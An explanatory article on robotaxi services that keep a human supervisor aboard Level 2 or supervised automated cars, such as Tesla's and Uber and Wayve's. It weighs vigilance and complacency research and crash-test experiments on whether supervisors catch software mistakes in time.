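# Taxi rides under supervised driver-assistance software: can a human ready to take over make the vehicle safe?

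## Level 2 software, human supervisors and the taxi services that use them

Some taxi services carry passengers in cars whose software steers, brakes and navigates traffic while a person on board watches the road and corrects its mistakes. Tesla has offered such rides in the San Francisco Bay Area since July 2025, and Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began offering them in London in September 2026. The companies present the human as a safeguard, but there is dispute over how well that safeguard works and who is responsible when it fails.

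In the spring of 2026, a reporter rode into Tilden Park, in the hills above Berkeley, in one of Tesla's Bay Area cars. The car was running Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the driver-assistance software that Tesla also offers to private owners. It reached a closed road and circled a roundabout three times. A Tesla employee, who was behind the wheel throughout, asked the passenger to change the destination in the phone app, but the park had no cell service. He drove to another part of the park himself only after the passenger asked him to take over. Sherwood News' *Confessions of a (former) robotaxi hater* reasonably treats the episode as a minor problem in a long run of smooth trips, but it is unclear who was driving during those three laps.

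Tesla treats the employee in the driver's seat as the driver. Its *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service* tells riders that the car is not autonomous, that it needs "active driver supervision", and that they should not distract the driver. Tesla (2026) wrote in comments to California's regulator of passenger carriers that a safety driver sits in the driver's seat on every ride in the state and can override the software at any time.

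That is clear on paper but less clear inside the car. On another of the reporter's trips, the car stopped about a telephone pole's distance down the road from an elderly passenger, who had to walk to it. When the reporter asked the employee why he had not pulled up beside them, he deferred to the car.

### What "Level 2" means

Tesla describes its California service as "SAE Level 2". SAE International, a society of engineers, publishes a scale from 0 to 5 that sorts driving systems by who does what. One part of the driving task is steering and controlling speed from moment to moment. Another is watching the road and responding to things such as a cyclist, a red light or a stopped lorry. The scale also considers the fallback, meaning whoever has to cope when the software fails or meets conditions that it cannot handle. Choosing the destination is not part of the task, which makes the Tilden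 Park ride an odd case. The car had no destination, but nothing in the account suggests that it steered or braked badly.

At Level 2 the software both steers and controls speed, while the human watches the road the whole time and must take over whenever needed, whether or not the car gives a warning. At Level 3 the software also watches the road, so the human may look elsewhere but must stay in the driver's seat and take over when the car signals. At Level 4 the software must bring the car to a safe stop without help if it cannot go on, though only within the area and conditions for which its maker designed it. Level 5 is the same without that restriction. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle* follows this scale, and California counts a car as autonomous only from Level 3 upwards.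 Software at Levels 3 to 5 is called an automated driving system.

The distinction between Levels 2 and 3 is important because software can make a mistake without detecting it. A silent failure is a mistake that comes with no warning to the human, such as a car drifting towards a barrier while its screen looks normal. At Level 2 the human is responsible for catching such a failure, whereas at Level 3 the human may be reading and relying on an alert, which a silent failure doesn't trigger.

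The level describes this division of roles, not how well the software drives. A system whose maker requires a human to watch at all times is Level 2, even if it drives a thousand miles without an error. A slow shuttle that parks itself whenever it rains can be Level 4. A Level 4 car also stays Level 4 when a company puts an employee at the wheel during testing, because the software is still intended to perform the whole driving task.

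Knowing that a taxi runs at Level 2 doesn't tell passengers how often its software errs, and riding in it for a few days tells them little. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Bull Spends 4 Days In San Francisco Testing The Robotaxi* (2026), a Tesla shareholder describes taking seven Bay Area rides in March 2026 and seeing two takeovers, in which a human resumes steering or braking. Both happened at the drop-off, where the employee drove the last 15 feet to a spot he preferred. Based on this "tiny sample", the cars seemed to the shareholder ready to run without a driver, though he acknowledged that Tesla's own data must show otherwise. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* explains why such samples mislead. Human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so a system could be much worse than a human and still complete 10 or even 100 rides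 without a visible mistake.

### Four people who might be watching

A supervisor's role is clearer from what the person can see and control, and how soon they can act, than from their job title. For example, Sherwood News calls the employee at the wheel in California a "safety monitor", while Tesla calls the same person a "safety driver".

A supervising driver sits in the driver's seat of a car using a Level 2 system and remains its driver. This person has a full view of the road and can use the mirrors, wheel and pedals without anyone's permission. Any delay comes from the time the person takes to notice that something is wrong and decide to step in. Tesla seems to take the risk of distraction seriously, at least from conversation. Most of the employees the Sherwood News reporter met followed a company instruction not to talk with customers, and none would say how often they had to intervene.

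The London cars carry a safety operator, who oversees an automated driving system that its developer does not yet trust to drive alone. The operator has the same seat and controls as a driver supervising driver-assistance software. Business Standard's *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service with safety driver* describes a person who can grab the wheel or tap the brakes. The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that the operator briefly took control at an intersection near Big Ben during a demonstration for the news agency AFP two days before the launch, and that a Wayve executive said this was exactly why the company starts with operators. The operator's job differs from a supervising driver's mostly in the purpose of the software and the company's plan to remove the human later. Both jobs make nearly the same demands on eyes, hands and attention,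 so findings about one should carry over to the other unless training or working conditions differ.

When Tesla opened its service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it used a different arrangement, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor could see the road about as well as a driver can but had no wheel or pedals, only a switch that could stop the car, according to Electrek (2025). Stopping is the right response to many hazards, but it does not help a car that needs to swerve or to clear a junction before crossing traffic arrives. On routes that used highways, the monitor sat in the driver's seat, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet reaches new milestone that should expel common complaint* (January 2026). This suggests that Tesla did not think a stop switch was enough at high speed.

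A remote operator is outside the car and sees only what its cameras and data link deliver. Some operators can drive the car over that link, while others can only advise the software or talk to the passengers. Tesla pointed out in its January comments that California's definition covered both. The state's new rules, adopted in April 2026, set separate standards for remote drivers and remote assistants. They also call for two-way links with a 30-second response time for police and fire crews, as Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports. At 30 miles per hour a car covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, though that response time was never meant as a standard for avoiding crashes. Remote help suits a car that has already stopped or is stuck going round a roundabout, but it is little use when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

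In California, Tesla's cars automatically contact a remote assistance team after detecting a collision or similar incident, and the team can tell passengers how to get out. Tesla (2026) told the regulator in a later filing that it also employs remote operators in the Bay Area, but that they back up the service in Austin.

### The services in December 2026

The table sorts the services by the human's position. Driverless taxis are there for contrast.

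| Kind of service | Example | Human and controls | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company fleet on a Level 2 system | Tesla, San Francisco Bay Area | Supervising driver with wheel and pedals | Running, with a driver in every car |
| Automated driving system with a safety operator | Uber and Wayve, London | Safety operator with wheel and pedals | In a one-year trial of up to 15 cars |
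| Automated driving system with a safety monitor | Tesla, Austin, from June 2025 | Safety monitor in the passenger seat with a stop switch | Driverless cars in service since January 2026; number of cars with monitors unknown |
| Ride-hailing driver's own car on a Level 2 system | Uber drivers who own Teslas | Supervising driver with wheel and pedals | In use; number of drivers unknown |
| Driverless service | Waymo, in 14 US cities by September 2026 | Nobody at the wheel; remote help | Expanding |

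Tesla's Bay Area fleet grew from 158 cars in January 2026 to roughly 500 by the time of the Sherwood News rides, and the cars still have a human driver. They were already serving San Jose's airport when California's regulator voted on 3 December 2026 to open airports to driverless taxis. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) explains that Tesla could serve the airport because the state treats a car with a human driver as a chauffeured ride.

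Electrek compared the Bay Area service at its launch to an Uber driver who owns a Tesla and switches on the software. The comparison is good as far as the driving goes. Several of the Sherwood News reporter's regular Uber drivers used Full Self-Driving on the job, and Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, approves of the practice. When the California regulator opened its review in 2025, its rules did not explicitly prohibit the practice or say how to do it properly. The employment is different, because Tesla owns its taxis and can tell its staff how to behave at the wheel. An Uber driver decides alone when to turn the software on and how closely to watch it, and the passenger may not know that it is on.

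In London, by contrast, passengers whom Uber matches with a Wayve car can switch to a conventional one before it arrives. Anyone who orders one of three standard kinds of ride can be matched. Wayve (2026) calls these "supervised autonomous rides", which does not specify the SAE level. The service belongs with the automated driving systems because Uber and Wayve intend to remove the operator once they have approval, though neither could give a date at the launch. The cars go anywhere in London except the airports. Uber's head of product spoke of starting with dozens of vehicles, but the approval from Transport for London covers 15, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. In Zagreb, the Croatian company Verne runs a similar service with software from China's Pony.ai, also with a supervisor on board.

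Austin's service has changed the most. It began with about a dozen cars, each with a monitor inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In January 2026 Tesla began running some cars with nobody from the company inside, although other Tesla cars appeared to be following them. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* suggests that the monitors had moved to the trailing cars, but Tesla did not explain what those cars were for.

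By April about 25 of Tesla's Texas cars were driverless. According to Understanding Robots, registrations in the state then rose from 181 at the end of July to 578 in the autumn. Tesla had also registered 158 Cybercabs there, which have no steering wheel or pedals, so at least those cars could not have had a supervising driver. The number of other cars that still carried a monitor is not public. In early December Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026) described the whole 690-square-mile Austin zone as driverless.

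Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the obvious comparison. It has around 4,000 vehicles and had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by July 2026. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August the state cleared it to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers between fixed stops in Las Vegas, and *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) lists a fully driverless service on the Las Vegas Strip as newly live at the start of December. Supervised taxis now compete with unsupervised ones, sometimes on the same streets, which makes it harder to argue that a human supervisor is the best anyone can do for now.

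### Three questions about the supervisor

Whether the human makes the ride safe depends on three questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee good answers to the others.

Supervision depends on the driver paying attention. A driver who is looking at a phone cannot catch a failure that the software doesn't warn about, and one who is watching the road but thinking about something else may miss it too. As the software improves, the driver has nothing to do for longer stretches, which can make it harder to stay attentive.

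To act in time, the supervisor has to see that the software is about to do something wrong, judge that it will not correct itself, and then steer or brake. Takeover time is the interval between a takeover request or a visible hazard and the first steering or braking movement. The employee in Tilden Park presumably noticed that he was passing the same trees again, but he still waited for the passenger to ask. That delayed the passenger by a few minutes, but at 60 miles per hour a car travels 88 feet in each second of hesitation.

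Whether software with a human supervisor is safer than an ordinary driver is a separate question from whether it is safer than the software alone, and a service's record is often not enough to answer either. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco stopped some autonomous taxis. Tesla told the regulator that all of its rides that day finished without interruption, and credited software that treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. It added that its drivers could have overridden the software at any point. Without a count of how often they did, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the software or the drivers kept the rides going.

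A supervised car can also be safer than the software alone but more dangerous than an ordinary taxi. Even if the driver catches nine in ten of the software's dangerous mistakes, the software may make so many that the ones the driver misses put the passenger at greater risk than an ordinary taxi driver would.

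## What theory predicts about a human supervisor

The safety of a supervised car depends on how often the software makes mistakes and how many of them the human corrects. Suppose that once every M miles the software makes a mistake that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in, and that the human catches a share c of these mistakes in time. The human misses the remaining 1 − c, so the car crashes once every M/(1 − c) miles. For the car to do no worse than a benchmark of one crash every B miles, the human must catch a share of at least 1 − M/B.

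An invented example shows how better software can put the passenger at greater risk. Suppose the benchmark is one crash every 500,000 miles and the software makes a mistake every 5,000 miles. The driver has to catch 99 of every 100 mistakes to meet the benchmark, and does. The company then improves the software until it makes a mistake only every 50,000 miles. The driver now needs to catch just 90 in 100, but after months of uneventful rides catches only 85, so the car crashes every 333,000 miles. Mistakes have become ten times rarer, but the share that the driver misses has risen fifteenfold, from 1% to 15%.

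The result is very sensitive to where c ends up:

| Miles between dangerous mistakes (M) | Share caught (c) | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 333,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.90 | 500,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.95 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 5,000,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.50 | 1,000,000 |

With the tenfold better software, the passenger is safer than before if c is above 0.90. More generally, the driver and software together become safer as long as the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than M. The problem need not be permanent, because software that errs once in 500,000 miles (last row) meets the benchmark even with the driver asleep. The risky period comes before that, when the software is reliable enough for the driver to relax but still needs supervision.

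In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) concluded from the same multiplication of software failures by failed rescues that a company testing automated driving on public roads needs a safety case, meaning a structured argument backed by evidence, that covers the supervisor as well as the software. In their view, a credible case shows that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor deals with failures adequately, and that the software fails in ways a human can supervise. Even an attentive driver can't help if the car leaves only a tenth of a second to react. Koopman and Osyk wrote about road tests, but suggested a similar analysis for production cars with advanced driver assistance, which would include a Level 2 taxi.

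### Crashes the formula leaves out

Real supervisors also cause crashes, which the formula leaves out. A supervisor can brake hard for a shadow, causing the car behind to hit the taxi, or grab the wheel during a safe manoeuvre and steer into the next lane. If the supervisor causes a crash every H miles, the crash rate per mile becomes (1 − c)/M + 1/H. With M at 50,000 and c at 0.95, missed mistakes alone cause one crash every million miles. If the supervisor also causes one every million miles, there is a crash every 500,000 miles.

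Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that safety drivers sometimes intervene needlessly because they doubt the car can handle unfamiliar traffic. Most of those interventions are presumably harmless, but a company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt may both raise c and lower H.

The software and the driver can also fail together. Low sun that washes out a camera image may dazzle the driver too. Suppose the driver catches 99% of mistakes in good visibility and none in heavy glare, and 5% of the software's mistakes happen in glare. Then c is about 0.94, and at M = 50,000 the car crashes every 840,000 miles instead of every 5 million. Applying a value of c measured only on clear days to all conditions would miss this effect, which a value measured over all conditions would already include.

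A machine's failure to detect something can sometimes cause its human supervisor to miss it too. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) describe a computer that highlights targets on a radar screen. When it fails to highlight a target, an experienced operator may overlook it, even though he would have spotted it without the aid. A taxi's dashboard display could similarly lead the driver to overlook a motorcyclist if it shows the lane as empty.

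### Why the human may catch less as the software improves

The reasons to expect c to fall when M rises come from psychology, not from the arithmetic, and some apply to taxis better than others.

The oldest evidence is from the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers looking for submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his 1948 clock test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report occasional double steps. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement.

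Mackworth measured the effect of time on watch, not of better software. The connection to M comes from other experiments, reviewed by the National Academies, in which people missed a larger share of signals when the signals came less often. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University in Canada, describes a disagreement among researchers about the cause that goes back to the early 1960s. Watchers may become worse at telling a signal from its background, want more evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Wanting more evidence is reasonable for someone who has learned that real signals are rare, and a supervising driver learns much the same thing from seeing the car resolve problems by itself a thousand times.

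If c starts high, even a modest decline greatly increases the number of missed mistakes. A fall from 0.99 to 0.89 multiplies them by eleven, which more than cancels a tenfold improvement in the software. A fall from 0.85 to 0.75 less than doubles them. But it is doubtful that a figure for a clock pointer carries over to traffic. In some of the experiments the National Academies describe, people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for hours with little or no decline, though they missed some signals throughout. In another, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal.

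Human supervisors face other problems besides time on watch. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the operators of automated industrial plants, who had to step in when the controls failed. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which tends to be the hard part. Meanwhile, the operator's manual skill fades from lack of use. A formerly experienced operator who takes over may overcorrect like a beginner, and then can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A car that steers steadily against a slow puncture would hide the fault in the same way.

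Operators at the plants Bainbridge described sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who had to take over suddenly had very little information to act on. A supervising driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but has only seconds to act where a plant operator might have minutes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training, even though it is tempting to spend less on supervisors as the software improves. Her claim that nobody can watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour looks too strong, given the experiments with more complex displays.

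People also check a machine less when it has usually been right, which psychologists call automation complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. They had 40 people use a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions and missed some of them. For some participants the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a low or a high level, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions the routine missed.

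*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes complacency as a higher rate of missed failures when a machine becomes more reliable. The 1993 experiment supports that only indirectly, because it mainly compared steady with changing reliability. When participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A supervising driver who only watches the road may be in the same position, but one who is also reading the ride app or thinking about the next pickup is closer to the participants who also had to steer and manage fuel.

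Endsley, a human-factors researcher, focuses on situation awareness, which means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more automated and reliable a system becomes, the less its overseers know about the situation and the less likely they are to take over successfully. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* lists misplaced trust, poorer feedback and the difference between active and passive processing among the causes. Someone who is steering looks for a gap in traffic because they need one, while a passenger can look at the same traffic for ten minutes and remember none of it. A supervising driver is somewhere between the two. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) compares automation to a lumberjack's tree, which falls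 harder the taller it is, because more automation improves routine performance but worsens the human response when the automation fails.

Zhao and colleagues apply this reasoning to test cars. They think better driving software most likely makes drivers less able to intervene when needed, because the drivers know less about the situation and are slower to believe that the car needs help. They also observe that a supervisor's success depends on the kinds of failure the software produces, which change with each version. So c can change even if the driver stays just as alert.

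Koopman illustrates this with stop signs in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. If a car stops at only half of them, its driver will be ready to brake at every one. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready when it runs the thousandth. Koopman expects drivers to learn this separately for each of the car's abilities, so someone may watch closely at motorway exits, where the car hesitates, but stop watching at traffic lights. Each kind of mistake would then have its own c. When engineers fix the frequent mistakes, which drivers expect and catch, the remaining ones are those drivers have stopped looking for, so the average c falls as M rises. The stop-sign case is hypothetical, but it seems the most convincing explanation of how c could fall from 0.99 to 0.85 for the invented driver above.

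### From looking to intervening

To catch a silent failure, a driver has to see the hazard, realise that the software will not handle it, decide what to do and then act. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) assume a similar order, in which drivers must perceive the situation, understand it and project what comes next before they can choose an action and carry it out. A driver who fails at any step does not catch the failure. If a driver succeeds 95% of the time at each of the four steps, after getting through the earlier ones, c is only 0.81. For c to reach 0.99, the driver has to succeed about 99.75% of the time at each step.

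Supervising adds a step to ordinary driving, which is realising that the software will not cope. When there is a stopped queue ahead, a supervising driver has to work out whether the car is about to brake, whereas an ordinary driver would just brake. Suppose the car is travelling at 40 miles per hour and usually starts to slow down 200 feet from a queue. Hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 75 feet, so a driver who notices at 200 feet that the car isn't slowing has about two seconds to get a foot on the brake. A driver who allows the car another 50 feet, because it is sometimes a little late, has about one and a quarter seconds. Waiting is usually sensible, since taking over every time would defeat the purpose of the software and might annoy the passenger. How long people really need has to be measured in experiments.

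A driver may notice something odd and still not understand it. Lecture slides from the National Academies describe people who intervene wrongly, too late or not at all because they don't understand what the automation is doing when it fails. Social factors also affect the decision to intervene. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*, about the London service, argues that oversight requires the expertise to recognise an error, the confidence to challenge the machine and the authority to step in. The Tesla employee in Tilden Park had the authority and the controls, but left the decision to his passenger.

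Driver monitoring, the sensors and warnings that check whether a driver is looking at the road or touching the wheel, covers little of this sequence. A driver approaching Koopman's thousandth stop sign can watch the road, hold the wheel and see the sign, yet still assume that the car will stop as it enters the junction. The monitoring system would register this driver as attentive throughout. Another driver might realise at once that the car will not stop for a pedestrian, swerve without checking the mirror and hit a cyclist. A gaze check can still catch a driver who is looking at a phone, but it is much less able to confirm that a driver is ready to take over.

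Some mistakes leave no time for any of these steps. Koopman cites sudden swerves and violent acceleration that even a professional driver would struggle to correct, and regards them as design defects that nobody should blame on the supervisor. If one dangerous mistake in twenty is of this kind, c in the formula cannot exceed 0.95, however attentive the supervisor is.

### The case for keeping a human at the wheel

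A human supervisor can still be useful. Two imperfect safeguards can do much better together than either alone, provided that they tend to miss different things. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, gives an example from laboratory safety. If their misses were independent, a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI system that spots 70% would together miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). With the same AI system, a tired researcher who spots half of the hazards would miss 15%.

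Radpour's AI system checks a human who gets tired, whereas in a supervised taxi the human who gets tired checks the software. Radpour also warns of the same complacency problem, in that the danger is greatest when people defer uncritically to the machine, because their misses are then no longer independent of the machine's.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that using two differently designed programs together typically made failure 10 to 100 times less likely, a smaller improvement than independence would predict. If a human supervisor did as well, c would be between 0.90 and 0.99, enough to satisfy the benchmark in the example once M reached 50,000. A human differs from a camera system more than two programs differ from each other, which should help, but a human can also become less attentive when the system has been working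 well.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2002) studies people who read X-ray films for cancer with help from a computer, and treats the difference between human and machine as a resource. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further and criticises human-factors engineering for treating human variability as a liability when few of its own solutions would work without it. A taxi driver relies on this human flexibility to understand a police officer's improvised hand signals. But the argument is strongest for slow, strange situations and much weaker for a failure that the driver must correct within two seconds.

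Defenders of road testing also point to learner drivers. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* notes that society lets teenagers practise on public roads with an adult beside them, although neither is perfect. A learner stalls, drifts and brakes late often enough to keep the adult alert, so the comparison is fair for immature software. Supervising mature driver-assistance software is more like riding with a spouse who has driven for twenty years, and few people watch the road closely as passengers in that situation.

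Companies may also be able to keep c from falling. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on performance or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in detection. According to *The vigilance decrement*, urging people to pay special attention had no effect. This favours short stints at the wheel over instructions to stay alert. Suppose that a driver catches 95% of mistakes in the first half hour and 80% after that. Over four unbroken hours c averages about 0.82, and with M at 50,000 the car crashes every 276,000 miles on average. If a break every half hour restores the driver completely, it crashes every million miles.

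Training is less certain to work. The National Academies cite several studies in which people who had practised with frequent signals did better later, even when the signals became rare. That suggests giving taxi drivers regular simulator sessions with many failures. Bainbridge also recommended simulator practice, but advised against making the real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. But Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, report complacency in experts as well as novices and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. The two findings are compatible if practice at catching failures helps and more hours with a working machine do not.

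A second person in the car could catch some of what the driver misses. If the driver catches 85% and a colleague catches half of the rest, c rises to 0.925, and the car with the tenfold better software in the example crashes once every 667,000 miles. But both people are watching the same uneventful road and trusting the same software. Parasuraman and Manzey found that teams as well as individuals show a related tendency to accept a machine's faulty advice, or to fail to act because it gave none. A colleague without pedals also has to warn the driver, which uses up part of the available time.

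### The missing value of c

Theory gives reasons to expect c to fall as the software improves, but it doesn't give a value for c or the rate at which it falls. Whether the pair becomes safer depends on that rate. The figures for clock pointers and simulated fuel gauges can't be used instead, because c depends on the driver, the hour, the road and the kind of mistake.

Companies' own records don't directly provide c either. Many companies count disengagements, meaning any switch from software control to human control. Zhao and colleagues explain that these counts are a poor guide to safety because they include needless interventions and omit dangerous moments that neither the car nor the driver noticed and that ended well by luck. To calculate c, a company would have to know which interventions prevented a crash and how many mistakes the driver missed.

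Even with perfect records, a company would need to observe about 200 dangerous mistakes to tell a c of 0.90 from one of 0.95. Its drivers would miss about 20 of them in the first case and about 10 in the second. At one mistake every 50,000 miles, observing 200 takes ten million miles of driving, and every miss is by definition a crash. Researchers who want an answer sooner have to stage the mistakes.

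## Experiments in simulators and on test tracks

Most experiments that stage failures follow the same plan. Volunteers let the software drive for a while, in a simulator or in a real car on a closed track, and then the researchers make it fail. In some experiments the car signals the driver to take over, and in others it heads for the hazard without warning. Cameras record where the driver looks, sensors in the wheel and pedals record the first steering or braking movement, and the researchers count the collisions.

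Whether an experiment includes a warning matters a great deal for a Level 2 taxi. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which volunteers worked on a memory task while the car drove itself along a motorway. A takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and each volunteer went through this nine times. This is a reasonable test of a Level 3 system, but it leaves out the hardest part of supervising a Level 2 system, which is noticing without help that something is wrong.

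*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Level 2. Its 24 volunteers sat in a simulated car that overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h (31 mph). In every automated run of about 103 seconds, the car steered towards a motorcyclist whom the software had supposedly missed. Each volunteer met eight of these silent failures in about a quarter of an hour. The researchers had told the volunteers that the software might cause collisions and that they would need to step in. If software made a dangerous mistake every 50,000 miles, a driver supervising it at an average of 25 mph would wait 2,000 hours for one.

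### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a Swedish experiment that used a real car and a longer wait before the hazard. The 106 participants were Volvo Cars employees who neither developed driving automation nor worked as test drivers. Each spent half an hour in the driver's seat of a Volvo that steered itself and kept its distance from the car ahead almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). Then the car ahead swerved aside and revealed either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane, about 60 metres, or three seconds, away.

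In the first of three experiments the Volvo braked by itself. In the other two it did nothing, so a driver who didn't act in time hit the object.

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Short instruction to supervise | None | 6 steered away; the car braked for everyone |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits | To look at the road | 5 crashed |
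| 3, first half | 30 | Half an hour of classroom training | To look at the road | 7 crashed |
| 3, second half | 30 | Half an hour of classroom training | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 crashed |

Without reminders, the drivers' attention soon wandered. More than a third of the first group looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely prevented this, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) in the second and third experiments still crashed. Classroom training that told drivers the car would not detect objects in the road made no clear difference to whether they crashed. Holding the wheel made no clear difference either, and seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on it.

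Victor and colleagues blame a mistaken expectation. The car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, so these drivers thought it would avoid the object. One was about to steer around the bag but held back, expecting the car to do it. If this explanation is right, a driver can see a hazard clearly and still not understand that avoiding it is the driver's job.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the videos of the same 76 people to time their reactions. Of the 46 who said afterwards that they had strongly trusted the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The object had been briefly visible over a crest some time before the car in front pulled out, and drivers with high and low trust first showed surprise at about the same moment, roughly seven and a half seconds before reaching it. But the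 typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. About a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, and none of them braked.

These timings are the best support for the expectation theory, because they separate seeing from acting. They also show that some drivers only narrowly avoided a collision. At 70 km/h a car covers 21 metres in 1.1 seconds but needs about 27 metres to stop, even with hard braking, so the typical high-trust driver could no longer stop and had to swerve. That was easy on a track with no other traffic, but a taxi driver with a bus alongside would not have had that option.

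Expectation is probably not the whole explanation, though. All but one of the drivers kept their eyes on the road for the final two seconds, but those who crashed had been less attentive before that. In the third experiment, 6 of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 3 of the 44 who didn't crash. The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave them after the event and crashing may have affected their answers.

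For this one kind of mistake, the estimate of c, the share of failures caught, is about 0.72, though with a sample of only 76 the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.81. A driver who catches 72% meets the invented benchmark of one crash every 500,000 miles only if the software makes such a mistake no more than once in about 140,000 miles. But Victor and colleagues didn't have anyone drive the same route by hand. Some ordinary drivers would presumably also hit a rubbish bag that appears three seconds ahead, so we can't tell from the 28% how much worse a supervising driver is.

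### Comparisons with ordinary driving

Pipkorn and colleagues describe an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and others that compared drivers using two kinds of cruise control. Adaptive cruise control normally slows down for a car in front, while plain cruise control only holds a set speed. When the car in front braked and the adaptive system failed to respond and gave no warning, its users braked later than the users of plain cruise control did. Neither group had been controlling its own speed, so the difference is hard to explain except by what the drivers expected the car to do.

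Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, both manually and hands-off with a Level 2 system. When driving manually, most people acted before a pedestrian or turning car became a danger, but with the automation on they tended to react afterwards. Misplaced trust is an unlikely cause, because the researchers had told participants that the software could not detect hazards. Lee and colleagues discuss the possibility that steering keeps a driver's eyes and hands working together and that automation disrupts this coordination. A simpler possible explanation is that participants were told to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to delay taking over. A taxi driver whose employer wants smooth, uninterrupted rides may feel a similar pressure.

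The evidence on noticing hazards, as opposed to acting on them, is more favourable to the supervisor. According to Lee and colleagues, simulator studies have generally found no major difference between Level 2 and manual driving. In one such study, by Greenlee and others, people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. They did about as well overall under automation as by hand, but their performance fell more steeply under automation as the drive went on, with more false alarms and more trouble telling dangerous events from harmless ones. A taxi shift is much longer than 40 minutes, but the vigilance research described earlier suggests that most of the decline comes early, so we can't assume that performance would keep falling at the same rate over eight hours.

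Wang and colleagues ran one of the larger recent experiments on silent failures. Each of their 48 drivers practised on one failure and then met six more while driving round a simulated town. The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 events analysed (about 15%). Drivers did much worse at night and when the hazard was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle.

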